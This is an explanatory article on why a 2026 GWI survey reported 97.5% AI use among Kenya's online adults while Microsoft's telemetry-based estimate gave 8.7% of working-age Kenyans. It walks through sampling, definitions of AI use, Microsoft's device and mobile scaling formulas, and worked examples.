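# AI use in Kenya: why one 2026 report says 97.5% and another 8.7%

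## What was reported about AI use in Kenya?

In the spring of 2026, two estimates of how many Kenyans use artificial intelligence (AI) were published within weeks of each other. A market research survey put Kenya first among 54 economies, at 97.5%. Microsoft, using its own usage data, put Kenya at 8.7%, behind 118 of the 147 economies it measured. News outlets widely reported the higher figure in August 2026, when at least one put both figures in a headline. Both are estimates by private companies, not official statistics, and they cover nearly the same months. But they are percentages of different groups of people, and the two companies define AI use differently.

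### The two claims

The 97.5% comes from GWI, a market research company that surveys internet users every quarter. It is the share of GWI's respondents in Kenya who had used at least one AI tool in the past month (Kemp, 2026). The survey covered only internet users aged 16 and over, so it excluded Kenyans who are not online. Across all 54 economies, GWI surveyed more than 240,000 people, and 81.2% of them had used AI in the past month. Kenya ranked first, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 94.2% and Indonesia with 93.6%. Several rich countries ranked much lower, including the United States with 71.5%, the United Kingdom with 62.8%, and Japan with less than half.

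A person who used AI once in the month counted as a user, so someone who asked a chatbot for a single recipe counted the same as someone who worked with one all day.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 8.7% of Kenyans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content on request. The percentage is of the whole working-age population, including people who are not online. The report's data table lists 17.8% for the world, 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates, 23.1% for South Africa and 10.1% for Nigeria. Kenya's share is the same as that of Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and slightly higher than the 7.6% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

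| | 97.5% | 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of whom | Internet users aged 16 and over | Everyone aged 15 to 64, online or not |
| What counts as use | Any AI tool, including AI features inside other software | A generative AI product |
| Period | The past month, asked in the fourth quarter of 2025 | The first quarter of 2026 |
| Method | Survey answers | Usage data from Microsoft software, scaled up |
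| World figure | 81.2% | 17.8% |
| Kenya's place | 1st of 54 | 119th of 147, level with five others |

### From a survey in 2025 to headlines in August 2026

GWI ran the survey from October to December 2025. The results appeared in April 2026 in the *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (the Digital report), a compendium of more than 600 pages on internet use around the world.

Kenyan journalists reported the 97.5% figure almost immediately. Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy for technology, held a briefing in Nairobi on 30 April. The next day, *Tech envoy* (Nabiswa, 2026), a story in the newspaper The Standard, reported the figure alongside news of the briefing. Monayo (2026), writing for the site Talk Africa, described the Digital report as newly released and kept the words "online adults". Kenya had topped this series before. In July 2025, *Kenya tops global rankings for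 ChatGPT use* (Kanali, 2025) reported that the country ranked first for use of one tool, ChatGPT.

Microsoft's report followed on 7 May, the date CoinGeek (2026) gives for the company's blog post. Kenya was a minor detail in the coverage. TechCentral (2026) led with South Africa, which had the highest share in Africa, and mentioned "Kenya at just 8.7%" further down the list. Microsoft's previous figure for Kenya, 8.1% for the second half of 2025, had received mildly favourable coverage within the country. Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average* compared it with lower figures for neighbouring countries. By the first quarter of 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had the same share as Kenya.

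Attention peaked in mid-August. Capital FM's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* (2026) announced the ranking on 13 August, and ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* (2026) also covered it. These stories reported a spring publication. GWI had not run a new survey in Kenya, and the answers behind the 97.5% were by then at least seven months old. A reader could easily have missed this because Capital FM gave no date for the survey and ITWeb Africa wrote that the polling ran "into 2026", whereas Kemp places it in the fourth quarter of 2025.

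Neither of those stories mentioned Microsoft's number. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026), published on iAfrica on 14 August, put both figures in the headline. *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* (Reframed, 2026), an undated article published after Microsoft's May release, also compared them and concluded that the two sources were "counting different things". That seems right, though incomplete. The Reframed article also calls Kenya's 8.7% the lowest of any significant African economy, which is a slight overstatement, since Ethiopia and Tanzania are lower in Microsoft's table.

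The difference in dates barely affects the gap. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, which includes the months of GWI's survey, was 8.1%, so matching the periods more closely would widen the gap by 0.6 percentage points.

Both series now have newer editions. Microsoft released one on 22 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), so the 8.7% figure is for early 2026 and is no longer the latest in its series. The next Digital report came out on 21 October, with a press release from Meltwater and We Are Social, *Digital 2027 Report* (2026). By then GWI's worldwide figure for online adults had risen from 81.2% to 85.2%, according to DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026).

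### Who the publishers are

News stories credit the 97.5% to several different names, because several organisations had a hand in it.

GWI, which asked the questions, surveys people about what they do online, which brands they discover and how they shop. The Digital report is written mainly for marketers and draws on GWI's surveys throughout.

Manochi, which researches digital behaviour, compiled the report and has managed production of the whole series since the April 2026 edition. Kemp has led that work since the series began in 2011. One of his colleagues at Manochi used to be GWI's global vice-president of trends, so the team has inside knowledge of the survey but also a connection to the company whose data it presents.

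We Are Social published the report in partnership with Manochi. Meltwater and We Are Social's *Digital 2026* (2025) describes We Are Social as a "socially-led creative agency", meaning that it makes marketing campaigns centred on social media. Its partner on the October 2025 edition was Meltwater, which sells media monitoring and consumer data.

The website DataReportal hosts the series, along with country-by-country pages of internet statistics. ITWeb Africa named DataReportal as the publisher, which is why the same 97.5% is attributed sometimes to DataReportal, sometimes to We Are Social and sometimes to GWI.

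Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which Hwang (2026) describes as a Microsoft think tank, published the 8.7% figure. Another Microsoft group, the AI for Good Lab, developed the measure, which *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced as AI User Share. Microsoft is mainly a software company and sells its own AI assistant, Copilot. In the accompanying blog post, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), Microsoft wrote, "No single metric is perfect", but called this one the strongest available for comparing countries.

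### What a percentage of AI users can mean

The 97.5% is a share of online adults, not of all Kenyans. The difference matters more in Kenya than in countries where nearly every adult is online. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), its country page for Kenya, put the number of Kenyans who did not use the internet at the start of 2025 at 29.6 million, or 52.0% of the population. That leaves about 27 million online, though the true number is probably somewhat higher, since DataReportal warns that internet statistics are published late. Even so, a figure for online adults leaves out a very large part of the country, and GWI never claimed that 97.5% of Kenyans use AI.

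The Digital report shows the same shift at world scale. Kemp applies GWI's figure of 81.2% to the roughly 4.95 billion internet users aged 16 and over, which gives 4.02 billion AI users. Those same users are 48.6% of all 8.28 billion people alive, a lower share because the denominator now includes children and offline adults.

GWI's 97.5% and Microsoft's 8.7% come from different methods, and neither is a count of every user. GWI surveyed people about their own AI use. A survey can cover use on any device, including a borrowed phone or a computer in a cybercafé, but people forget, guess, or understand "AI" differently from whoever wrote the question. Microsoft relies on telemetry, the usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. Telemetry does not depend on memory, but a company can collect it only from devices that run its software and has to estimate everything else. Our World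 in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes an earlier round of the Microsoft data, explains that the figures come from anonymized usage on Microsoft platforms, "scaled up" to represent each country's working-age population.

The remaining difference, perhaps the least obvious, is what counts as using AI. A standalone AI tool is a site or app whose main purpose is generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Embedded AI is part of a product that people use for some other reason. According to DataReportal, GWI's figure includes chatbots, the AI overviews in Google's search results, AI functions in Google Workspace and Microsoft Office, and tools such as Canva (for graphics) and Grammarly (for correcting prose). Under this definition, someone who searches Google and sees an AI overview can count as an AI user. Kemp cites search summaries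 in arguing that such high numbers are plausible.

The figures depend heavily on how broadly AI use is defined. Kemp reports 2.42 billion users of standalone generative AI platforms, about 60% as many as the 4.02 billion adults who use AI of any kind, and warns that the smaller total may count some people twice. A rough comparison is possible for Kenya too. In the 2025 ranking that Kanali reported, 42.1% of Kenya's internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, less than half the 97.5% given in the same report series for the same kind of respondent. The two figures are some months apart, and the share using any standalone tool would have been higher than 42.1%, since ChatGPT is only one of them.

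### An example with 100 people

The following example uses an imaginary country of 100 people, all aged between 16 and 64. Its numbers are invented to be close to the published ones, so they are not evidence of the real split in Kenya.

Forty of the 100 people use the internet, and 39 of those 40 came across some form of AI last month. Thirty of the 39 saw it only within another service, usually as a summary above their search results. The other nine opened a chatbot.

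A survey company that asks the 40 internet users whether they used any AI will find that 39 did, which is 97.5%. A software company that wants to know what share of all 100 people used a standalone tool will arrive at nine, or 9%. Neither has made a mistake. There are four percentages to be had from this one country:

| | Used any AI (39 people) | Used a standalone tool (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
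| Share of the 40 people online | 97.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of all 100 people | 39% | 9% |

The top left and bottom right figures in the table differ in two ways. Counting everyone instead of only internet users multiplies the figure by 40/100, which lowers it from 97.5% to 39%. Counting only standalone tools then multiplies that by 9/39, which lowers it to 9%.

The example so far assumes that both companies know the truth about their 100 people, which real companies don't. Suppose the software company receives data only from laptops, and three of the nine chatbot users use a laptop while the other six use a phone. The company records three users and has to estimate the rest. If it estimates four phone users instead of six, it publishes 7% instead of 9%. Now suppose two of the 39 people who told the survey company they had used AI had not, perhaps because they were thinking of the spelling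 correction on their phones. The correct figure would be 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, instead of 97.5%. Each company has miscounted two people, which is a small share of the survey company's 39 but more than a fifth of the software company's nine.

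## How did the Digital report arrive at 97.5%?

The 97.5% comes from about 1,000 people in Kenya who filled in a questionnaire in English on their phones in the last quarter of 2025. The questionnaire was part of GWI Core, GWI's main survey of internet users. GWI then weighted the answers to represent Kenyans who are online.

### How GWI surveys Kenya

GWI finds respondents through panel companies, which keep large pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. It usually works with two to five of these companies in each country, according to the survey's methodology document (GWI, 2024). They reward people with cash, vouchers, loyalty points, prize draws or donations to charity. The document does not name the companies that work in Kenya or describe how they recruit there. In a separate document about its American survey, GWI (2024) writes that panel companies typically recruit through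 online advertisements, sponsored posts, messages and partner websites. If Kenyan panels recruit the same way, they will mostly find people who spend a lot of time online.

The invitation does not mention what the survey is about, so technology enthusiasts should be no more likely to accept than anyone else on the panel. GWI tells respondents only at the start of the survey that the questions are mainly about digital attitudes and behaviour.

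GWI sets quotas for age, gender and education. If women aged 25 to 34 make up 10% of a country's internet users, for instance, GWI makes sure they are 10% of the sample. In most countries it sets no quotas for income, region or ethnicity, because reliable figures for the online population are often missing. It uses education as a rough substitute for income.

GWI then weights each respondent by the number of internet users that person represents. It calculates the number of internet users by multiplying the population of each age group by the share of that group who are online. In 2024 it estimated that 69% of Kenyans aged 16 to 64 were online, and the average Kenyan respondent represented 22,000 people, so a thousand respondents represented about 22 million. On that scale, 97.5% is roughly 21.5 million people, and the 25 or so respondents who had not used AI represent the other 550,000.

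The 69% is higher than the 35% in Reuters Institute's *Kenya* (2025), a country profile from a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, mostly because the 35% is a share of all 56 million Kenyans, including children. That 35% amounts to about 20 million people, close to GWI's 22 million. GWI's definition may explain some of the remaining gap, because its *Sample composition* counts anyone in Kenya who uses the internet or owns a smartphone as an internet user.

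In most countries GWI runs a full survey, which people mainly take on computers, and a shorter one for phones. Kenya, Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria get only the phone version, according to GWI's *The mobile survey and the brand & media module*. GWI's *Core Research via Mobile* (2019) explains that GWI could not reach enough people on computers and tablets in those four countries to form a representative sample. The phone version had about 43 questions in 2019, and GWI estimates that it takes 40 to 50 minutes in countries with slow connections. GWI's list of survey languages shows only English for Kenya, not Swahili.

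Kemp gives only the worldwide number of respondents, but GWI had surveyed 4,000 Kenyans a year, or 1,000 a quarter, since 2018, according to its methodology document of October 2024. The worldwide total in that document, 960,000 a year, works out to the same 240,000 a quarter that Kemp reports for late 2025, so the Kenyan sample was very probably still about 1,000.

According to the same document, GWI surveys only people aged 16 to 64 in Kenya because it struggles to find enough older internet users. Kemp describes the respondents behind the 97.5% as people aged 16 and above, which is true of GWI's survey as a whole but not of its Kenyan sample.

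### What the AI question covers

GWI asks the same questions in every country and adapts the lists of brands to each one. It offers the questionnaire for download on its help pages. Kemp describes what the AI figure covers but does not reproduce the question or its answer options. The wording could matter a lot, because someone may well tick "AI summaries in search results" on a list but might answer no to a plain question about using AI.

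The figure includes AI embedded in other software, so an office worker who lets Microsoft Word redraft a paragraph would count as an AI user even if she had never opened a chatbot. Kemp does not break down the Kenyan figure by type of tool.

The question may also have been quite new. GWI added AI questions to its survey in the third quarter of 2025, so the 97.5% could come from a question it had asked only once before. GWI's older question about the kinds of websites and apps people use had no option for AI. Kemp points this out when he compares AI use (81.2% of online adults worldwide) with search engine use (79.3%), since the two percentages come from different questions.

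Statisticians are still working on a standard definition of AI. An expert group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has recommended a common definition for designing household surveys. It also advised keeping technical language out of the questions, after some members warned that such language could confuse respondents, especially where people speak many languages or literacy is low.

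### Where the 4.02 billion and 2.42 billion come from

The Digital report applies GWI's 81.2% to all the world's internet users aged 16 and over to get its estimate of 4.02 billion adult AI users. This assumes that AI use is as common in countries outside the survey, where almost a fifth of the world's internet users live, as in those inside it. Kemp thinks the assumption is cautious, because respondents in less developed economies tend to report more AI use than average. He adds that if only 10% of internet users under 16 used AI, the total would pass half of the world's population. His rounded figures give a total of 4.14 billion, which is almost exactly half.

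The 2.42 billion users of standalone generative AI come from a different calculation, which barely uses GWI's survey:

1. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Similarweb, a company that estimates web and app traffic, found about 1.27 monthly users for every weekly one, which gives about 1.15 billion a month.
2. Similarweb's data also showed that just over 63% of visitors to chatbot sites visited only ChatGPT. Kemp took the other 37% to be people who do not use ChatGPT, and so added 662 million, for a total of 1.81 billion.
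3. For mainland China, where many foreign chatbots are blocked, Kemp used a report by CNNIC, the country's internet information centre. It found that 42.8% of internet users there used generative AI. This added about 600 million people and brought the total to 2.42 billion.

Step 2 seems to contain a mistake. If 63% of visitors use only ChatGPT, the other 37% include people who use both ChatGPT and another chatbot, and step 1 already counted them. It is unclear how many such people there are. In the extreme case that all of the 37% also use ChatGPT, the world total would be about 1.76 billion. Because of the risk of double counting, Kemp asks readers to refer to "active GenAI users" rather than people.

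Kemp's conclusion that roughly 60% of AI users use standalone platforms is also unreliable, because the 2.42 billion total includes children and the 4.02 billion total does not. The 2.42 billion can't be converted into a figure for Kenya either, because every number in it is for the world or for China.

The wider definition of AI greatly raised the series' headline figure. For the October 2025 edition, Meltwater and We Are Social announced that "over 1 billion people use AI every month". Six months later the figure was about 4 billion. Kemp estimates that the number of people using standalone tools grew by 1.4 billion over a full year, so more than half of the increase in the headline figure came from counting embedded AI.

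### First of 54

"Highest in the world" means highest of the 54 economies in GWI's survey. Six of them are African: Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. GWI does not survey the rest of the continent, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda. If Kemp is right that internet users in poorer countries use AI more, a country that GWI does not survey could rank close to Kenya or above it.

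The table sets the AI figures that Kemp reports beside the details of each country's sample in GWI's methodology document.

| | Used AI in the past month | Respondents per quarter | Ages covered | Share of that age group online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 97.5% | 1,000 | 16–64 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 94.2% | 1,750 | 16–64 | 100% |
| Indonesia | 93.6% | 6,250 | 16–64 | 84% |
| China | 86.4% | 24,000 | 16–64 | 79% |
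| All 54 economies | 81.2% | 240,000 | Varies | Varies |
| United States | 71.5% | 25,000 | 16 and over | 96% |
| United Kingdom | 62.8% | 10,000 | 16 and over | 96% |
| Japan | Under 50% | 10,000 | 16 and over | 86% |

The figures for the bottom three countries in the table include people over 64, while those for the top four do not. By late 2025, GWI was surveying older people in 19 of its 54 markets, nearly all of them rich. Kemp reports that fewer than half of respondents aged 65 and over had used AI, so including them lowers a country's figure, but only modestly. For example, GWI's population tables imply that about a fifth of Britain's online adults are 65 or older. If 40% of them used AI, the figure for Britons aged 16 to 64 would be about 68% instead of 62.8%, still far below Kenya's.

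Kenya's young population does not explain its lead either. Across all 54 economies, 89.4% of respondents aged 16 to 24 had used AI. Even a Kenyan sample made up entirely of that age group would fall short of 97.5% if its members used AI at the same rate.

How people answer surveys varies by country, which could explain part of the ranking. GWI's *The role of respondent recall & interpretation in survey data* reports that respondents in Japan tend to give reserved answers, which lowers GWI's figures for attitudes and some behaviours there. Respondents in Brazil and India are more likely to agree with statements and to tick several options. GWI does not place Kenya in either group.

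Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025* (2026), a 21-country survey for Google that did not include Kenya, found a similar order. In the United Arab Emirates, 85% of respondents had used generative AI in the past year, as had 84% in Nigeria, compared with 40% in the United States and 42% in Japan. This makes it less likely that GWI's ranking is a quirk of its questionnaire, but the same pattern could appear if surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated people in cities.

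### Testing the Kenyan figure

Sampling error, the uncertainty from surveying some people instead of everyone, is the smallest of the problems. If 97.5% of a random sample of 1,000 people say yes, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.975 × 0.025 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point. Calculated the same way, the margin on Kenya's 3.3-point lead over the United Arab Emirates is about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to have put Kenya first. Weighting would widen these margins somewhat.

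But the formula is for random samples, and panel members chose to join. GWI acknowledges in *Sample composition* that the fewer people are online in a country, the more affluent, educated, urban and young its internet users tend to be compared with everyone else. GWI makes no claim about people who are offline, but its panel members may also differ from other internet users, which is a harder problem. A Kenyan who goes online a few times a week on a small data bundle, mostly to use WhatsApp in Swahili, is unlikely to spend 45 minutes on a survey in English. Quotas for age, gender and education only partly correct for this.

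The Reuters Institute surveys Kenyans about their news habits. Its *Country and market data* (2025) describes the Kenyan data as representative of "younger English-speakers rather than the national population". A similar description probably applies to GWI's Kenyan sample.

How much this matters depends on the people GWI did not reach. If, for example, half of Kenya's internet users resembled GWI's respondents and 60% of the other half used AI last month, the true figure for all online Kenyans would be about 79%. Nobody can work out the real split from GWI's data, but this kind of error could easily be many times larger than the one-point margin.

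Over-reporting could also inflate the figure. GWI removes people who finish too fast or repeatedly answer in a pattern, and it reviews those who contradict themselves or choose "none of the above" too often. In its American survey, it removes about 10% of respondents. These checks are good at catching careless people, but they wouldn't catch a single wrong tick, which is enough to count a non-user as an AI user.

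Still, wrong ticks alone could hardly produce a figure of 97.5%, because only non-users can falsely claim to be users. If the true figure were 80%, 200 of the 1,000 respondents would be non-users, and 175 of them would have to say they had used AI to reach 97.5%. Even if half of all non-users said so, which would be a lot, the true figure would still be 95%.

There is also some direct evidence on false claims, from the United States. Researchers sometimes put an invented product on a list to see who ticks it. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point*, an American questionnaire, includes a fake AI service called Clarity. In a survey Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI, fewer than 0.5% of 2,021 American adults said they had used "Clarity AI" in the past week. Kenyan panel members may answer differently, and the test cannot detect people who sincerely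 mistake another phone feature for AI.

Kemp's own cross-check is a more useful test of GWI's data. In the survey, 31.2% of respondents worldwide said they had used ChatGPT in the past month, which GWI scales up to 1.03 billion people. The calculation from OpenAI's user numbers gives 1.15 billion, including children and people in countries that GWI does not cover. The two figures are close enough to suggest that respondents overall do not wildly exaggerate their use of a tool they can name.

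"Any AI tool" is much vaguer than ChatGPT, and the evidence on it is less reassuring. In China, GWI found that 86.4% of online adults had used AI in the past month. CNNIC found that 42.8% of internet users were using generative AI in December 2025, the same quarter as GWI's survey. CNNIC included children and asked about a narrower category, so both figures can be right. Still, GWI's figure was about twice CNNIC's in a country where GWI surveys 24,000 people a quarter.

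GWI's general defence of its surveys is that people mostly report what they have "meaningfully engaged with" and leave out websites they opened by accident or saw only briefly, but it offers no measurements to support this. If it is true, it weakens Kemp's argument that high figures are plausible because AI summaries appear at the top of Google's results, since many people presumably glance at a summary and move on. Search also could not easily account for the whole Kenyan figure. Outside China and Russia, 86.1% of online adults say they use a search engine in a typical month, so unless search engine use is far more common in Kenya, some of the 97.5% must have encountered AI elsewhere.

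GWI has run at least two more waves of the survey, for the first and second quarters of 2026, so the 97.5% may no longer be its latest result for Kenya. The worldwide figure rose to 85.2% in the October 2026 edition, but Kenya's could have moved in either direction, and could have risen by at most 2.5 percentage points. The worldwide figures are not perfectly comparable over time, because GWI stopped surveying Russia after 2025 and warns that this may slightly shift its global results.

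## How did Microsoft arrive at 8.7%?

Microsoft started from records of what people do on Windows computers, without asking anyone in Kenya about AI. It scaled these records up to everyone aged 15 to 64, most of whom do not go online by computer. By the rough reconstruction below, about three-quarters of the people counted in the 8.7% use AI only on a phone, and Microsoft inferred their number. GWI's population estimates imply that about 32 million Kenyans are aged 16 to 64, so 8.7% is around 2.8 million people.

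The method comes from Misra and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2025. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 still refers readers to that paper for the details. In outline, the calculation is a product of three terms:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The actual calculation is more complicated because the second term is not a share of the population and Microsoft accounts for phone users by addition.

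### What Microsoft observes

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless their users opt out. The data come from more than 1 billion devices worldwide, according to an earlier Microsoft report quoted in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The data show whether a user visited particular websites.

The first input is the share of these users who visited at least one of 19 AI tools. Nine are general chatbots with an international audience: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Google Gemini, Grok, Meta.ai, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral.ai and Perplexity. Three have narrower purposes: Character.ai for talking to invented characters, Midjourney for making images and Khanmigo.ai for tutoring. The other seven mainly serve Russia, China or South Korea: Alice, GigaChat, NanoSemantics AI Assistant, ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen, Xiaowei and CLOVA X.

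A single visit is enough to count as a user. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out that AI features inside other software do not count. A Kenyan whose only use of AI is reading the summaries above her Google results is therefore an AI user in GWI's survey but not in Microsoft's data. The same is presumably true of someone who uses Meta's assistant only inside WhatsApp, since the list includes Meta's website but not WhatsApp.

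Misra and colleagues leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, an average of three minutes a day. Our World in Data explains that this threshold applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, not just AI use, and that a person who passes it needs only one visit to a chatbot to count as an AI user.

The rule tends to raise the result by excluding light users. In a group of 100 computer users, for example, 20 might hardly use their computers. If one of those 20 and 24 of the other 80 visit a chatbot, the share is 25% with everyone included. Without the light users, it is 24 out of 80, or 30%.

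The rule exists because many light users do most of their browsing on another device or in another product, where Microsoft cannot observe it. That makes sense for someone with a work laptop and a tablet at home, but in Kenya the rule may also remove people who use a computer occasionally and do not use AI at all. If the records track accounts or devices rather than individuals, a cybercafé computer with 30 customers a day could also count as one user. The paper does not explain how Microsoft handles shared computers.

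Opt-outs call for another adjustment. In countries where a smaller share of users than average send their data, Misra and colleagues mix the country's AI share with the world's:

adjusted share = s × country's share + (1 − s) × global share

Here s is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate. If users in a country share data at half the average rate, its adjusted share is halfway between its own and the world's. Countries with above-average opt-in rates keep their own share.

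The paper gives parts of Europe as the main example and does not publish Kenya's opt-in rate. If that rate is low, part of the 8.7% reflects how people in other countries use AI. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility*, a critique of Microsoft's work, argues that blending reduces regional differences and undercounts adoption. Blending does reduce regional differences, but it undercounts adoption only where computer users use AI more than the global average, because everywhere else it raises the figure.

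### From computers to the whole population

The next step is to estimate how many people have a computer. Misra and colleagues do it in four stages:

1. They count the Windows devices active in a country in a month.
2. They divide by Windows' share of the country's PCs and tablets, using figures from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. This gives the total number of PCs and tablets.
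3. They divide that total by the working-age population, which gives the number of devices per person.
4. They rescale the result, because in rich countries it can exceed 1:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country with more devices per person than 90% of the others gets about 1.

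In an example with invented numbers, the lowest ratio in the world is 2 devices per 100 people, the 90th percentile is 92, and one country has 7. That country's factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × (7 − 2) ÷ (92 − 2), or 0.15. The rest of the calculation treats 15% of its people as computer users, although it has only 7 computers and tablets per 100 people.

Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 because their estimates for countries with few devices would otherwise be "unrealistically low". They may be right, but they chose the number rather than measuring it. For a country near the bottom of the range, the 0.1 makes up most of the factor (two-thirds in the example).

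Kenya is probably such a country. In the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter as Microsoft's 8.7%, 98.2% of Kenyan internet users went online by smartphone and 5.8% by laptop, according to Communications Authority figures reported in Mwanaspoti's *How smartphones are driving Kenya’s digital economy*. The website Khusoko adds, from the same source, 0.9% for tablets and 0.6% for desktop computers. At most 7.3% of internet users therefore used a laptop, tablet or desktop, and the share of everyone of working age was smaller still, but Microsoft's device factor for Kenya cannot be less than 10%.

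To account for phone use, Misra and colleagues multiply each country's desktop AI share by its ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which they take from StatCounter. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, they use the regional average instead. They chose this cutoff because only about a tenth of countries exceed it.

Because of this cap, a small difference in web traffic could nearly halve a country's estimated number of phone users. If the regional average is 2, a ratio of 3.5 stays at 3.5, but a ratio of 3.7 drops to 2.

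Some people use AI on both a computer and a phone, so the last step is to subtract the overlap:

AI User Share = D + M − D × M

D, the desktop share, is the share of computer users who use AI multiplied by the device factor. M, the mobile share, is D multiplied by the traffic ratio. Their product is the right overlap only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. They surely are more likely, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so the formula subtracts too little and slightly overestimates the total.

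Microsoft also describes the measure as adjusted for internet penetration. None of the published formulas includes internet penetration as a term, so it affects the result only indirectly, through the number of devices and the traffic ratio.

### A worked example, and a ceiling

In this invented example, 30% of a country's observed computer users visit an AI tool, the device factor is 0.15, and mobile traffic equals desktop traffic, so the ratio is 1.

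- Desktop share: 30% × 0.15 = 4.5%
- Mobile share: 4.5% × 1 = 4.5%
- Overlap: 4.5% × 4.5% = 0.2%
- AI User Share: 4.5% + 4.5% − 0.2% = 8.8%

That is close to Kenya's figure. If every computer user visited an AI tool, the desktop and mobile shares would each be 15%, the overlap would be 2.25%, and the result would be about 28%. Microsoft could not report a higher figure for this country, even if the entire population used ChatGPT, because its method estimates the number of AI users on phones only as a multiple of the number it finds on computers.

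Kenya's ceiling depends on its ratio of phone to computer traffic, which Misra and colleagues do not publish for individual countries. The ratio can be estimated from Similarweb's *Kenya Mobile vs Desktop vs Tablet Traffic Market Share* (2026), which puts phones at 75.72% of Kenyan web traffic in June 2026. If nearly all the rest came from computers, the ratio is about 3.1. StatCounter's ratio could well be different, since the two companies collect their data separately.

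The table gives the ceiling for two device factors and two ratios. The last column shows the share of Kenyan computer users who would have to be AI users for the result to be 8.7%.

| Device factor | Mobile-to-desktop ratio | Highest possible AI User Share | Computer users who use AI, if the result is 8.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 38% | 22% |
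| 0.15 | 3.1 | 55% | 14% |

With a ratio near 3, the ceiling for phone-first countries rises from 28% to somewhere between 38% and 55%. That is no longer absurd for a country where estimates of internet penetration run from about 35% of the whole population to 69% of working-age adults. But the ceiling is still too low if GWI's 69% is correct and nearly all of those people use chatbots.

The last column is harder to explain. The device factor is never less than 0.1, so a ratio of 3.1 means that at most 22% of the computer users behind Kenya's estimate used any of the 19 tools. Kenyans with computers are presumably richer and better educated than other Kenyans, and more likely to have office jobs. Yet in the 2025 ranking from the Digital series, ChatGPT alone had been used by 42.1% of online adults in Kenya. Perhaps GWI's panel is unusually keen on AI, or Microsoft's records miss many visits.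 The cap may also have replaced Kenya's traffic ratio with a lower regional one, in which case the share of computer users who used the tools would be closer to 44%. Microsoft could settle this by publishing the inputs.

At a mobile-to-desktop ratio of 3.1, the 8.7% consists of about 2.2% of working-age Kenyans who use AI on a computer (some of them also on a phone) and 6.5% who use it only on a phone. The 6.5% depends on two assumptions that Misra and colleagues call "difficult to validate". One is that the ratio is the same for AI as for the web in general. The other is that people behave in much the same way on both kinds of device, and that this does not change over time.

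A more basic problem is that Misra and colleagues use a ratio of web traffic to scale up a number of people. By the Communications Authority's count, Kenyans who go online by smartphone outnumber those who use a computer or tablet by at least 13 to 1. But phones account for only about three times as much web traffic as computers, probably because someone at a laptop opens many more pages and because much of what people do on phones happens in apps. If phone users were as likely as computer users to use AI, scaling by traffic would undercount AI users on phones about fourfold.

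Phone owners may be much less likely to use a chatbot than laptop owners. A Kenyan with a laptop is often a student or an office worker with reasons to use one, while many phone owners buy small data bundles and mostly send messages. The 0.1 in the device factor also pushes the estimate up. The errors in the estimate partly cancel out, but nobody knows how closely, so it is hard to tell whether 8.7% overestimates or underestimates chatbot use.

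### Kenya's figures over time

Microsoft has published three figures for Kenya:

| Period | Kenya | World |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8.7% | 17.8% |

The first estimate for Kenya, 7.83%, comes from the paper by Misra and colleagues, who pooled data going back to late 2024. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) added the second in January 2026, and the May report added the third. From the first estimate to the third, Kenya's share grew by about 11% of its starting value, compared with 18% for the world.

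None of the three comes with a margin of error, and small changes in the inputs can move them. If the traffic ratio went from 3.1 to 3.4, for example, Kenya's estimate would rise from 8.1% to 8.7% even if no more people used AI on a computer. That change in the ratio corresponds to a rise of less than two percentage points in phones' share of web traffic. The paper does not specify whether Microsoft updates the ratio for each edition. Kenya's increase may well be real, since nearly every country's figure rose, but a change of 0.3 or 0.6 points is not strong evidence on its own.

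The latest period is also shorter, at a quarter rather than half a year. If Microsoft counts everyone who visited a tool at any time in the period, people had less time to be counted, and the latest increase was larger than reported. If it averages monthly figures, the length makes no difference.

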